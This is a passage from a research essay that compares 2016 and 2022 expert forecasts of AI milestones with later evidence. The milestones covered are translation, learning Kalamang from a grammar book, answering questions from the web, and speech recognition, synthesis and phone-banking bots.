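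*GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the milestone's comparison than the earlier studies because it grouped the human translators by experience. It compared GPT-4 with junior, mid-level and senior translators on news, technology and biomedical texts, translated in both directions between Chinese and English, Russian and English, and Chinese and Hindi. Annotators found that GPT-4 made about as many errors in total as the junior translators and more than the mid-level and senior ones. It translated less well when the languages were less common in its training data, and it was weaker on the Chinese–Hindi pair. GPT-4 typically erred by translating too literally, whereas the human translators sometimes read too much into the background.

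Junior translators translate for a living, so a system that matches them should also match a fluent amateur. The comparison is the right kind, but the study does not quite prove that the milestone was met. Total errors do not capture everything that makes a translation useful, and the study covered only three language pairs, while the milestone specifies "most popular languages".

The verdict depends heavily on which languages count as popular. Hindi has several hundred million speakers, so it is popular by any ordinary measure, but it has far less text online than German. AI translation of truly rare languages was much worse in 2023. Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on 204 languages in *ChatGPT MT* and found that it did worse than traditional translation systems on 84% of them. Most of those languages are not popular, so the milestone does not require them.

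The annual WMT machine translation (MT) competition gives the broadest human evaluation of the later models. Its 2024 general task covered eleven language pairs, including English into Czech, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, and used texts including news, social media posts, transcribed speech and literature. For *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general large language model (LLM) not built especially for translation, came first or joint first in nine of the eleven pairs. The report's subtitle was "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet".

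Arabic, the remaining difficult language the milestone names, was not among the eleven. *WMT24++* (Deutsch, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) extended the same test material to 55 languages and dialects, including Egyptian and Saudi Arabic. Language models scored higher than the other systems in all 55. These scores came from automatic metrics, programs that estimate quality by comparing a translation with the source or with a human version, and Deutsch and colleagues cautioned that human judges should confirm them. The scores also don't show that the best system in a language translates as well as a person.

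WMT's 2025 round included English into Egyptian Arabic, and the organisers made the test harder because ordinary texts no longer separated good systems from each other. Kocmi and colleagues (2025), in a paper subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", picked source texts that are difficult for machines to translate, supplied them as whole documents of several paragraphs, and had professional annotators judge about half of the 30 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest system in most of the pairs they judged. The 2025 task also included languages such as Maasai and Bhojpuri, but a poor result in those would not count against this milestone.

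### Novels and other difficult texts

A sceptic can still object that "most types of text" includes more than news and social media. Machine translation has most clearly fallen short of human translation on literature. In *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (Karpinska and Iyyer, 2023), professional translators judged passages from novels in 18 language pairs. They preferred GPT-3.5's translations of whole paragraphs to its sentence-by-sentence translations and to Google Translate's. They still found critical errors in GPT-3.5's work, including omitted passages.

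Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024) compared nine systems with published human translations in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* The professionals' translations were better, and even the newest models translated more literally and with less varied wording than the professionals.

Both studies again compare machines with professionals, here with translators good enough for a publisher to hire. The milestone compares the machine with an amateur on every type of text. An amateur would also struggle with a novel, or with a contract or medical report, where the difficulty is knowing the right term in the other language, so a hard type of text lowers the human score as well as the machine's. Poetry may be an exception, since some bilingual amateurs have a good ear, but the milestone only requires most types of text.

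A better objection is that machine translations sometimes omit text. A fluent amateur might write an awkward sentence but would rarely skip a paragraph without noticing. For a reader who can't check the original, a fluent translation with an unmarked gap is worse than a clumsy complete one, and an error count may not give the gap enough weight.

### Dating the amateur translator

The earliest defensible date is March 2018, when Hassan and colleagues published their results. Their system beat non-professional translators in Chinese, which the milestone names as a difficult language. CUBBITT's Czech results from the same year make it less likely that the Chinese result was due to chance in one test set. Choosing this date means treating the human standard as the core of the task and leaving the range of texts and languages untested.

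On a strict reading, the best date is June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By then GPT-4 had matched junior translators in a limited set of languages, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led in most of the WMT language pairs on a good variety of texts. This date assumes that a system at least as good as a junior professional is also at least as good as an amateur, which seems safe. It also assumes that quality in Arabic was close to quality in comparable languages, which the automatic scores support but don't prove. No published test directly compares a system with unskilled bilinguals across most popular languages and text types, so a judge who requires one would leave the milestone open.

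GPT-4 may well have been good enough when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Using that date would make the headline forecast 1.2 years too late and the raw median almost exactly right.

The table counts from the middle of each survey, as for the essay. A minus sign means that the forecast was too early.

| Forecast | Even odds by | Too late by, if reached March 2018 | Too late by, if reached June 2024 |
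|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 raw median | mid-2023 | 5.2 years | −1.1 years |
| 2016 headline | mid-2024 | 6.2 years | −0.1 years |
| 2016 median of those who gave chances | mid-2026 | 8.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 2019 raw median | autumn 2024 | 6.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 2022 raw median | mid-2027 | 9.3 years | 3.0 years |

The 2016 headline forecast was right to within weeks by the strict resolution date, but that precision is luck, since the forecast had 42 respondents and the date rests on judgement. By the early date, every forecast was much too late, and the 2019 and 2022 respondents were predicting something that had already happened. The choice of resolution date matters at least as much as the choice of forecast for translation, whereas the choice of forecast mattered far more for the essay.

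Levermore (2023) marked the milestone "FALSE" as of February 2023, and Alexander also listed it as unmet that June. Both verdicts make sense on the strict reading, since the evidence then covered mainly news and few languages. Levermore's table shortens the task to translating "as well as bilingual humans", which leaves out that the humans are unskilled. Anyone who grades from the short label is therefore likely to require better translation than the milestone does.

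### A language with one parallel text

The other milestone is much harder. A machine has to translate a text from a newly discovered language into English as well as a team of human experts, using only one other document available in both languages. The organisers compared this document to the Rosetta Stone, whose parallel Greek and Egyptian texts allowed scholars to decipher hieroglyphs. They also specified that the language is difficult and that every word in the new text appears in the parallel document.

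The 2016 headline forecast was 16.6 years, or 2033, from 35 respondents. Unusually, the two forms of the question agreed. People who answered in years gave 20 years for a 50% chance, and people who answered with probabilities gave a 50% chance within 20 years, which both correspond to 2036. The headline is three years earlier because some respondents with early dates lower the average. Levermore noticed that the usual pattern was reversed at the ten-year mark, where people who answered with probabilities gave 20% and people who answered in years gave 10%.

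In 2022, the raw median forecast for translating an unknown language was 2032, four years earlier than in 2016. The forecast for ordinary translation had moved four years later, so the gap between the two shrank from thirteen years to five.

Respondents also forecast when a machine could translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films, a task of intermediate difficulty. In the 2016 survey, the headline figure and raw median were both 10 years, or 2026. The 2022 raw median was 2028. In 2023, neither Levermore nor Alexander thought a machine had done it.

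### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Newly discovered languages are hard to find, but researchers can use one that models have had little exposure to. Kalamang is spoken by fewer than 200 people in western New Guinea and is almost absent from the internet. The linguist Eline Visser spent years documenting it and wrote a full grammar. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, including Visser, gave language models the grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences to and from English.

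The test's metric, chrF, measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. It gives credit for partly correct words, which is useful in a language whose words take many endings, but it doesn't measure whether a sentence makes sense. For comparison, a person who had never encountered Kalamang learned it from the same materials and took the same test.

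| | Kalamang into English | English into Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Human learner | 51.6 | 57.0 |

These models could read only part of the material at a time. In early 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could read the whole grammar at once. The Gemini team (2024) reported in *Gemini 1.5* that it translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person who had learned from the same content. It still did worse than that person from Kalamang into English, the direction the milestone requires.

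Meta ran the same test on Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. With half of the book, the model scored 54.0 into Kalamang and 46.4 into English. With the whole book, it scored 50.8 and 46.7, so the second half did not help and may have made it harder for the model to find what it needed.

### Grammar or examples

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) explained why extra pages might add so little, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* A grammar contains explanations of how the language works and example sentences with their translations. The researchers gave each to a model on its own. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the examples, and results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which the models had seen before. They also trained a small conventional translation model further on the translated examples and got results comparable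 to those of a large language model with the book.

The explanations did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical. Aycock and colleagues concluded that people who want machines to translate rare languages should collect translated sentences first.

This result weakens the popular account that a model can learn a language from a grammar book as a linguist would. It is mildly encouraging for the survey milestone, however, because a Rosetta Stone provides only parallel text, which is the part of the Kalamang materials that improved the model's translations. If the model had needed the grammatical explanations, the experiment would have shown little about a task that does not supply them.

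The Kalamang test still differs from the milestone in important ways. The human standard was one learner with limited time, and a team of expert linguists would do better. The materials included a word list and examples that a field linguist had chosen to illustrate the language, whereas an ancient decree or a stray letter would not have been written for that purpose. The test also used short sentences, while the milestone requires translating a text. The test was harder in one respect, because the milestone assumes that every word appears in the parallel document and the test did not guarantee this.

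A standard type of puzzle in high-school linguistics olympiads is closer to the milestone's task. It gives students a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations and asks them to translate more. *PuzzLing Machines* (Şahin, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2020) collected about 100 of these puzzles in 81 languages, and the neural systems of the time performed poorly on them. *LingOly* (Bean, Hellsten and colleagues, 2024) tested newer language models on a wider set of olympiad problems. The best model got 38.7% of the harder ones right, and some of its correct answers came from what it already knew about the languages. These puzzles are easier than an undeciphered text because each has a small vocabulary and a solution that its author has confirmed.

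### No date yet for the unknown language

As of October 2026, no published test shows a machine matching a team of experts on this task, so the milestone has no confirmed date under a strict reading. Models in 2026 are much stronger than those in the Kalamang and olympiad studies, and one of them might pass a fair trial. Visser's grammar is free to download, so later models may have trained on it, and a good score on Kalamang would now be weaker evidence than it was in 2023. A fair trial would be hard to arrange because it would need a language with no published description and a team of linguists willing to compete.

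The most generous resolution date is February 2024, when Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is too lenient, because it counts translation in the wrong direction and a comparison with one learner instead of a team. If the date were accepted, the 2016 headline forecast would be 8.9 years too late, the 2016 raw median 12.3 years and the 2022 raw median 8.4 years.

If the milestone is still unmet, no forecast of its 50% date has failed yet. The 2016 respondents gave it a 10% or 20% chance of being met by the middle of 2026, depending on how the question was asked, and either number is consistent with it still being unmet. If a system convincingly meets it before the end of 2026, the 2016 headline forecast will have been about six years too late.

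## Answering questions from the internet better than an expert

Three of the 2016 milestones concern questions that people usually answer by searching the web. The organisers described each task and gave sample questions.

| Task | Sample questions | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | What is the poisonous substance in oleander plants? How many species of lizard live in Great Britain? | Beat an expert on the topic who has internet access |
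| Open-ended factual questions | Why do my lights dim when the microwave comes on? In what cases will home insurance pay for a new roof? | Beat an expert on the topic who has internet access |
| Questions with no definite answer | What causes the demographic transition? Is the thylacine extinct? How safe is seeing a chiropractor? | Give good answers |

The factoid and open-ended tasks cover "any" question that is "easily Googleable", so a system that answered questions about plants well but questions about insurance badly would fail. The system must also find its answers on the internet.

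An expert with a browser is very hard to beat on an easy question. A botanist will name oleander's poison correctly nearly every time, so a machine can match the botanist but can hardly do better, unless "better" includes faster or clearer. The lizard question leaves slightly more room to do better, because Britain has three native species and some introduced ones, and a good answer would make clear which are counted. For questions with no definite answer, the organisers dropped the comparison with an expert.

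### Forecasts from 2021 to 2032

The 2016 headline forecasts were 7.2, 9.8 and 10 years, which correspond to August 2023, March 2026 and the end of May 2026. Between 38 and 47 people answered each question.

Respondents were least sure about when AI would be able to answer questions that have no definite answer. According to Levermore's table, they estimated a 10% chance within 4 years and a 90% chance within 17.5 years.

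By the summer of 2022, the raw median forecasts were 2026.5 for factoids, 2027 for open-ended questions and 2032 for questions with no definite answer, according to Alexander. The expected wait had fallen from five years to four and a half for factoids and from ten years to five for open-ended questions, but was still ten years for the third kind. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents expected none of the three to take more than ten years.

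The 2022 respondents expected AI to master questions with no definite answer much later than the other two tasks, although that task has the easiest standard of the three. They probably paid more attention to how hard the questions were than to how good an answer had to be.

### How a model answers from the web

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. It can state false facts as fluently as true ones, an error researchers call hallucination, and it has no record of the sources of what it learned. A search engine helps with both problems because the model can look for a relevant page and base its answer on it.

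*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind, built at OpenAI from GPT-3. At each step, the model receives a written summary that includes the question and the part of the web page it is currently on. It replies with a single command, such as searching Bing, following a link, finding a phrase on the page, scrolling or going back. It can also quote a passage, which saves the text with the page's title and domain name. It then receives a new summary, which is its only record of the earlier steps.

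The model browses until it ends the session or reaches a limit on the number of actions or the length of its quotations. If it has saved at least one quotation, it then receives the question and the quotations and writes an answer that cites them.

An answer with citations is easier to check but can still be wrong, because the model can accurately quote a page that contains errors or write a sentence that its quotation doesn't support.

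### WebGPT and people with the same browser

Nakano and colleagues took most of their questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Many questions on the forum are similar to the one about dimming lights. One question in the test set, why society decided that certain words are "bad", resembles those in the milestone about questions with no definite answer.

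The team first collected about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the browser and trained the model to imitate them. It then collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers, and trained a second model to predict those choices. In the final test, the best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and the second model picked one. No person helped choose the answers, so they count as the machine's own work, unlike the GPT-3 history essay of 2021.

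Judges compared WebGPT's answers with those of the people it had learned from and preferred WebGPT's 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Both sides used the same browser and cited sources, and the judges considered accuracy, coherence and usefulness. Nakano and colleagues credit the result to training on human preferences, because a model that only imitated those people would probably not beat them.

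WebGPT also beat the forum's most popular answers 69% of the time. For this comparison, the team removed the citations and hired new judges who knew little about the project. Nakano and colleagues put less weight on this one than on the 56% result, because many forum questions attract only a few low-effort answers and because judges can't easily check facts without references.

The 56% is a narrow win over people who answered a mixture of forum questions and weren't specialists in each subject. An electrician answering the question about dimming lights would know which causes are common and which are dangerous, and might notice a mistake on a plausible web page. The judges mostly assessed accuracy from the quotations, because the team wanted to spare them from doing their own research. This made it easier for them to tell whether an answer matched its sources than whether the sources were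 right.

WebGPT did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions chosen because a common misconception leads some people to answer them wrongly. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. The 75% is slightly inflated because refusals to comment counted as true, as did the roughly 3% of answers that were empty after the team shortened them.

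The questions in TruthfulQA are deliberately misleading, so WebGPT would presumably make fewer mistakes on questions like the one about oleander. The chiropractor question is more like those in TruthfulQA, since many people hold firm and mistaken views about medicine, and a system that searches the web will find those views.

### PaperQA2 and researchers with a week to search

The test closest to the milestone's comparison with an expert came from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, a system that answers questions from scientific papers. It searches for papers by keyword and splits them into passages, and a language model summarises the most promising passages and scores their relevance. The system can also follow citations from one paper to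 another before it writes an answer. It used an average of 14.5 papers per question.

The test had 248 multiple-choice questions, mostly about obscure findings in recent papers. Each answer was in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and the team discarded any question that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source. Every question included the option that there was not enough information to answer.

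The nine human competitors had a PhD in biology or a related science or were studying for one. They had about a week, could use any online tool and their institution's journal subscriptions, and earned $3 to $12 per question depending on how well they did. This is a much stronger human standard than most such comparisons use, although a biologist is not necessarily an expert on each paper's subject.

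Skarlinski and colleagues reported accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. PaperQA2's accuracy was 66.0% and the researchers' was 67.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its precision was 85.2% and theirs was 73.8%, a significant difference. These figures imply that PaperQA2 left more questions unanswered than the researchers did and gave fewer wrong answers.

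| | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| Researchers with web access | 68% | 8% | 24% |

PaperQA2 found the right answer about as often as the researchers did, but it gave a wrong one half as often, because it declined more questions. *Aviary* (2024), a paper on a later version of the system, calls this superhuman precision and human-level accuracy. The standard deviation of the researchers' precision was 9.6 points, so the best of them probably came close to PaperQA2.

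FutureHouse designed both PaperQA2 and the test, and used the test to improve PaperQA2. To check whether the system was overfitted to the questions, the team wrote 101 new ones after finishing most of the engineering. PaperQA2's accuracy on these was not significantly different.

These questions were much harder than those in the milestone, so the result is difficult to apply to it. PaperQA2's advantage came from detecting when it had not found the answer. On easily googleable questions, PaperQA2 and the experts would both nearly always find the answer, so that advantage might disappear.

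### Faulty citations

The same team used PaperQA2 to write Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. Experts then graded 375 statements from 240 pairs of articles without knowing whether each statement came from the system or from Wikipedia.

| | PaperQA2's articles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported by the source | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but not supported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

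PaperQA2's citations failed to support its statements about one time in seven. Some of these statements were true but had the wrong reference. About half of the errors were reasoning errors, where the text contradicted its sources or went beyond them. Wikipedia's pages on genes had more than twice as many reasoning errors in a sample of the same size.

PaperQA2 also searched the literature for claims that contradict each other. Experts agreed with 70% of the contradictions it found in a sample of 93 biology papers. The task has no set answers, and the experts who checked the results may have disagreed among themselves.

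Skarlinski and colleagues expected a language model without search to do much worse. Every search-based system they tested except Elicit, a commercial research assistant, beat the leading models that worked from memory. The language model inside the system also mattered. When they used GPT-3.5 to summarise passages, the system was less accurate than it was without summaries. Adding a search engine to the first ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, might therefore not have been enough to match specialists on difficult questions.

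### Lawyers and law professors

Law is a useful test for the other two milestones because many legal questions are open-ended and some have no settled answer. The milestone's question about roof insurance is a legal question about what a contract covers.

Vals AI (2025), a company that tests AI products, gave legal research questions to several specialist legal tools and ChatGPT. It concluded that both kinds of product could give highly accurate answers to the questions it used. The products sometimes failed to find the documents they needed. ChatGPT and Midpage, a legal research tool, each reported this eight times, and another tool, Alexi, did so twice. In these cases, ChatGPT often said that it could not find a judgment or law and then answered from its own knowledge.

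Answering from memory sometimes earned ChatGPT partial marks, but it doesn't meet the milestone, which requires the machine to find the answer on the internet. It's also risky for the user, because answers from memory are the most likely to include an invented case. ChatGPT did at least tell the user that it had found no source.

Salinas et al. (2026) compared language models with experts directly. Sixteen American law professors wrote 40 typical questions for courses on contract law and answered them. They then judged 2,918 anonymous comparisons between professors' and models' answers. On average, the models' answers won 75% of the time, and the models did about as well as the best professor. The judges flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of the professors'.

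The judges were experts and largely agreed with one another, so the models probably didn't succeed by impressing people who couldn't spot mistakes. This is an advantage over the WebGPT comparison. However, Salinas et al. tested short answers for students, not web research. The professors may also have taken less care over 40 short answers than a lawyer would take with a client's problem. The biologists in the PaperQA2 test, by contrast, had a week and a financial incentive to get each answer right.

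### Better on average, more popular or more reliable

"Better than an expert" could mean that the machine is right more often, that people prefer its answers, or that it makes fewer mistakes. The evidence differs for each.

| Comparison | Right more often | Preferred | Fewer mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT and people with the same browser | | Yes, 56% | |
| PaperQA2 and researchers with web access | No, about equal | | Yes, 12% wrong against 24% |
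| Language models and law professors | | Yes, 75% | Yes, 3.5% harmful against 12.1% |

For factoids, the milestone should depend on how often the machine is right and how often it misleads, rather than on which answers people prefer. Good writing doesn't make an answer about the number of lizard species more accurate, and people may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. PaperQA2 had the better record on misleading answers, but it declined more than a fifth of the questions, and a system that must answer "any" question can't decline many.

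Judges' preferences make more sense as a measure for open-ended questions, provided that the judges know the subject. An answer about why lights are dimming can be accurate but still poor if it omits the one cause that calls for an electrician. An expert judge would notice the omission, but checking each statement against its source would not reveal it.

On a question with no definite answer, a machine could get every fact right and still answer badly by presenting one side's view as settled. A good answer about chiropractors, for example, would separate what researchers have established from what they dispute, and say how serious and how rare the known harms are. On TruthfulQA, 54% of answers from WebGPT, an early system, were both true and informative.

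### Why both graders said yes

Levermore marked all three question-answering tasks as achieved by February 2023, and Alexander dated them to 2022. Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT had met five new milestones, which the 2022 respondents had predicted would take five, four, five, ten and nine years. Those figures fit the three question-answering tasks, sorting long lists of numbers, and explaining a computer's moves in a game.

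ChatGPT understandably persuaded both graders, since it would attempt almost any question in ordinary language and usually gave a sensible reply, which no earlier public system had done so well. But the milestone describes finding an answer on the internet, and its expert is allowed to look things up. The ChatGPT of November 2022 could not search the web, though a lenient grader could count its training text, which came largely from the internet. Neither grader cites a test in which ChatGPT beat an expert who could look things up.

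Levermore's short labels may also have made the tasks look easier. His table calls the open-ended task "Answer open-ended questions well", which leaves out the comparison with an expert, and describes the questions with no definite answer as "unanswered". He was much stricter about the history essay, relying on a teacher's grade. If he had asked for equally direct evidence on factoids, he would probably have marked that task as not achieved too.

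His verdict on questions with no definite answer holds up better. He required a public demonstration, and WebGPT had provided one in December 2021.

### Dating the three tasks

For questions with no definite answer, the earliest defensible date is December 2021. WebGPT searched the web and wrote answers that judges slightly preferred to those of people doing the same search, which is a fair test of "good" when the milestone names no expert. On a strict reading, WebGPT falls short because one in four of its answers on TruthfulQA was false. The law professors' judgments show that later models meet the strict standard, at least in one subject where much depends on interpretation. Salinas et al. published in June 2026, so the strict standard was met by then at the latest.

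For open-ended questions, December 2021 is also defensible, but only barely, and only if a careful amateur with a browser can stand in for an expert. That is a large concession, because the milestone requires an expert. The contract-law comparison did involve experts, but it covered one subject and didn't test web research, so the date under a strict reading of the milestone is still open.

Respondents expected AI to achieve the factoid task first, but its earliest defensible date, September 2024, is later than those of the other tasks. WebGPT was worse than people on short questions, and ChatGPT launched without web search. In September 2024, PaperQA2 gave fewer wrong answers than researchers with full web access. Choosing this date assumes that "better" means more reliable and that a result on hard biology questions carries over to easy questions on other subjects. None of these studies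 tested a specialist with a browser on everyday factoids, so the strict date is open here as well. The assistants of late 2026 use much stronger models than PaperQA2 did and might well pass such a test, though perhaps only by tying with the expert.

The table compares the forecasts with Alexander's date, taken as ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and with the earliest defensible date for each task. A minus sign means the forecast was too early.

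| Task and forecast | Even odds by | Years too late, if reached November 2022 | Years too late, by earliest defensible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoids, 2016 raw median | mid-2021 | −1.5 | −3.3 |
| Factoids, 2016 headline | August 2023 | 0.7 | −1.1 |
| Factoids, 2022 raw median | start of 2027 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Open-ended, 2016 headline | March 2026 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Open-ended, 2016 raw median | mid-2026 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
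| Open-ended, 2022 raw median | mid-2027 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| No definite answer, 2016 headline and raw median | mid-2026 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| No definite answer, 2022 raw median | mid-2032 | 9.6 | 10.6 |

Judged by the earliest defensible date for each milestone, the 2016 respondents' forecasts were too early for factoid questions and too late for the other two tasks. The 2022 respondents' forecasts were too late for all three. They expected AI to take ten years to answer questions with no definite answer, which WebGPT had arguably already done.

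On the strict reading, the 2016 forecast for giving good answers to questions with no definite answer was right to within about a month if machines first did so in June 2026, and too late if they did so earlier. If the factoid task is still unmet in October 2026, the 2016 headline forecast for it was more than three years too early and the raw median more than five. If the open-ended task is also unmet then, both 2016 forecasts for it would be too early by about half a year or less. The 2022 forecast dates for both tasks would still be in the future.

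## Holding a conversation: telephone banking and the Turing test

People who telephone a bank usually want it to do something as well as answer their questions. The 2016 survey asked when a machine could provide phone banking "as well as human operators can, without annoying customers more than humans". The organisers added that the work includes many one-off tasks, such as ordering a replacement card or explaining part of the bank's website.

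Grace and colleagues received 31 responses, which gave a headline forecast of August 2024 and a raw median of mid-2022. The second ESPAI ran just as that median date arrived, and its respondents forecast the milestone for 2027, five years later, according to Alexander.

### Four abilities in one call

To handle such a call, a machine has to recognize the caller's words, work out what the caller wants, act on it, and reply in speech the caller can understand. Acting on the request means checking who is calling, applying the bank's rules and changing the right record, and mistakes there cost money.

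The survey also had separate milestones for transcribing speech and reading aloud, both with higher standards than telephone banking requires. For transcription, a machine must take down speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" as well as a typical person can. For reading aloud, it must turn a written passage into a recording that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor's. The headline forecasts were March 2024 for transcription and the end of May 2025 for reading aloud. In 2022 the raw median for each was 2027, the same as for telephone banking.

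The raw medians from 2016 put telephone banking in 2022 and both speech milestones in 2026. This surprising order may only reflect that different people answered each question, but it is also plausible in itself. Requests to a bank are fairly predictable and an automated system can ask callers to repeat themselves, so it could serve them before it could transcribe a stranger in a crowded bar.

### Transcribing speech

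In October 2016, less than four months after the survey closed, Microsoft announced that its software had equalled people at transcribing telephone calls. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, adds or leaves out, divided by the number of words spoken. The tests used two standard sets of recordings: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk freely. Professional transcribers had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, while Microsoft's system had 5.8% and 11.0%.

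IBM disputed the human error rates used in the comparison. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) hired other transcribers, who got 5.1% of the words wrong on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, where IBM's system got 10.3% wrong. Microsoft matched the 5.1% on Switchboard later that year, but careful transcribers were still well ahead on CallHome, a harder test made up of family calls with interruptions and private references.

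Neither result would meet the milestone, which requires varied accents and background noise, because these recordings have little of either. Accents were a serious weakness of commercial systems at the time. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues ran interviews with white and Black Americans through the systems of five large companies. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers.

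OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of speech from the internet, in September 2022, and said it approached human accuracy and robustness. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared British listeners with Whisper and another family of speech recognisers. They added artificial noise or pub noise to the speech, and recorded some of the speakers in face masks. The large version of Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise.

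The listeners in that study were a fair stand-in for the milestone's "typical human", unlike the professional transcribers of 2016. But Patman and Chodroff varied the noise and not the accent, so they did not test half of the milestone's wording, and a pub is the kind of noisy environment that respondents would have had in mind. When Alexander graded the milestone in June 2023, he listed it as met in 2022 in one table and as unmet in two others. Whisper is probably why he gave the 2022 date.

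### Reading aloud

In December 2017, Shen, Pang and colleagues described Tacotron 2, a neural system from Google whose speech sounded nearly as natural as a recording. Listeners rated its sentences 4.53 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.58 for a professional speaker's recordings. They still slightly preferred the recording when they heard both versions of a sentence side by side. *NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found no significant difference between ratings of synthetic and recorded sentences for one voice. That voice belonged to a volunteer who reads audiobooks, not to an actor, and the test used single sentences, which do not reveal pacing faults that appear over a whole passage.

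Later studies asked listeners directly whether a voice was real, which is closer to the milestone. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 voices, half of them synthetic. Listeners took 41% of the generic synthetic voices for human, against 58% of the voices cloned from particular people and 62% of the real ones. The generic voices would plainly fail the milestone. The clones nearly pass with ordinary listeners, who often mistook real voices for synthetic ones too. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found much the same, with listeners identifying cloned voices as synthetic only about 60% of the time.

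The survey specified an expert listener, and none of these tests used one. A sound engineer or a phonetician might notice things the public misses, particularly in a long, emotional passage.

### Simulated customers

A machine that hears and speaks perfectly may still order the wrong card for a customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* to test the abilities needed besides hearing and speaking. One language model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight or returning goods. The model being tested has to talk to this customer, follow a written company policy and use software tools that read and change a database. The test compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so a polite conversation that ends in the wrong refund counts as a failure.

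GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. When Yao and colleagues gave it the same shop task eight times, it succeeded on all eight attempts less than a quarter of the time. This reliability matters to a bank because thousands of customers make the same request. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all eight succeed with probability *p*⁸, so a model that is right 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight.

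Scores have risen a great deal since. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its own model, GPT-5.2, had completed 98.7% of the telephone-company tasks in a successor to the benchmark that also requires the customer to carry out steps on a device. The tests use typed messages and simulated customers, who can't be annoyed, so they provide little evidence about the milestone's second condition.

### Bots and real customers

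The best-known deployment is at Klarna, a Swedish bank and payments company. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. It said customers rated the assistant as highly as human agents, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and the average request took under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna had a commercial reason to publish these figures. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people for customer service again.

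Commonwealth Bank of Australia's case is closer to the survey's milestone than Klarna's, because its bot answered telephone calls, while Klarna's customers typed. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 jobs because the voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime to handle them. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that it had misjudged whether it needed the roles.

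A reversal is weak evidence about what was feasible, but it is some evidence that the bots already in use were not as good as the staff they replaced.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) gives better evidence because it reports a randomized experiment. More than 6,200 customers of a financial-services company received a sales call from either a bot or a human worker. When customers did not know that the caller was a bot, it sold as much as the proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. When the call opened by disclosing that the caller was a bot, purchases fell by almost 80%. The calls followed a tight script on a subject the company had chosen, so they were much easier to handle than a call from a customer with an unexpected problem. But the disclosure result bears on the annoyance condition, because customers put off by knowing that they are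 talking to a machine would be annoyed even by one that did everything right.

That reluctance may be fading. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a spoken interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and they made 12% more offers to applicants the AI had interviewed. Of those given the choice, 78% chose the AI. But an interviewer, unlike a telephone banking agent, controls the conversation and does not have to fix problems with a customer's account.

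### Dating the three speech and service milestones

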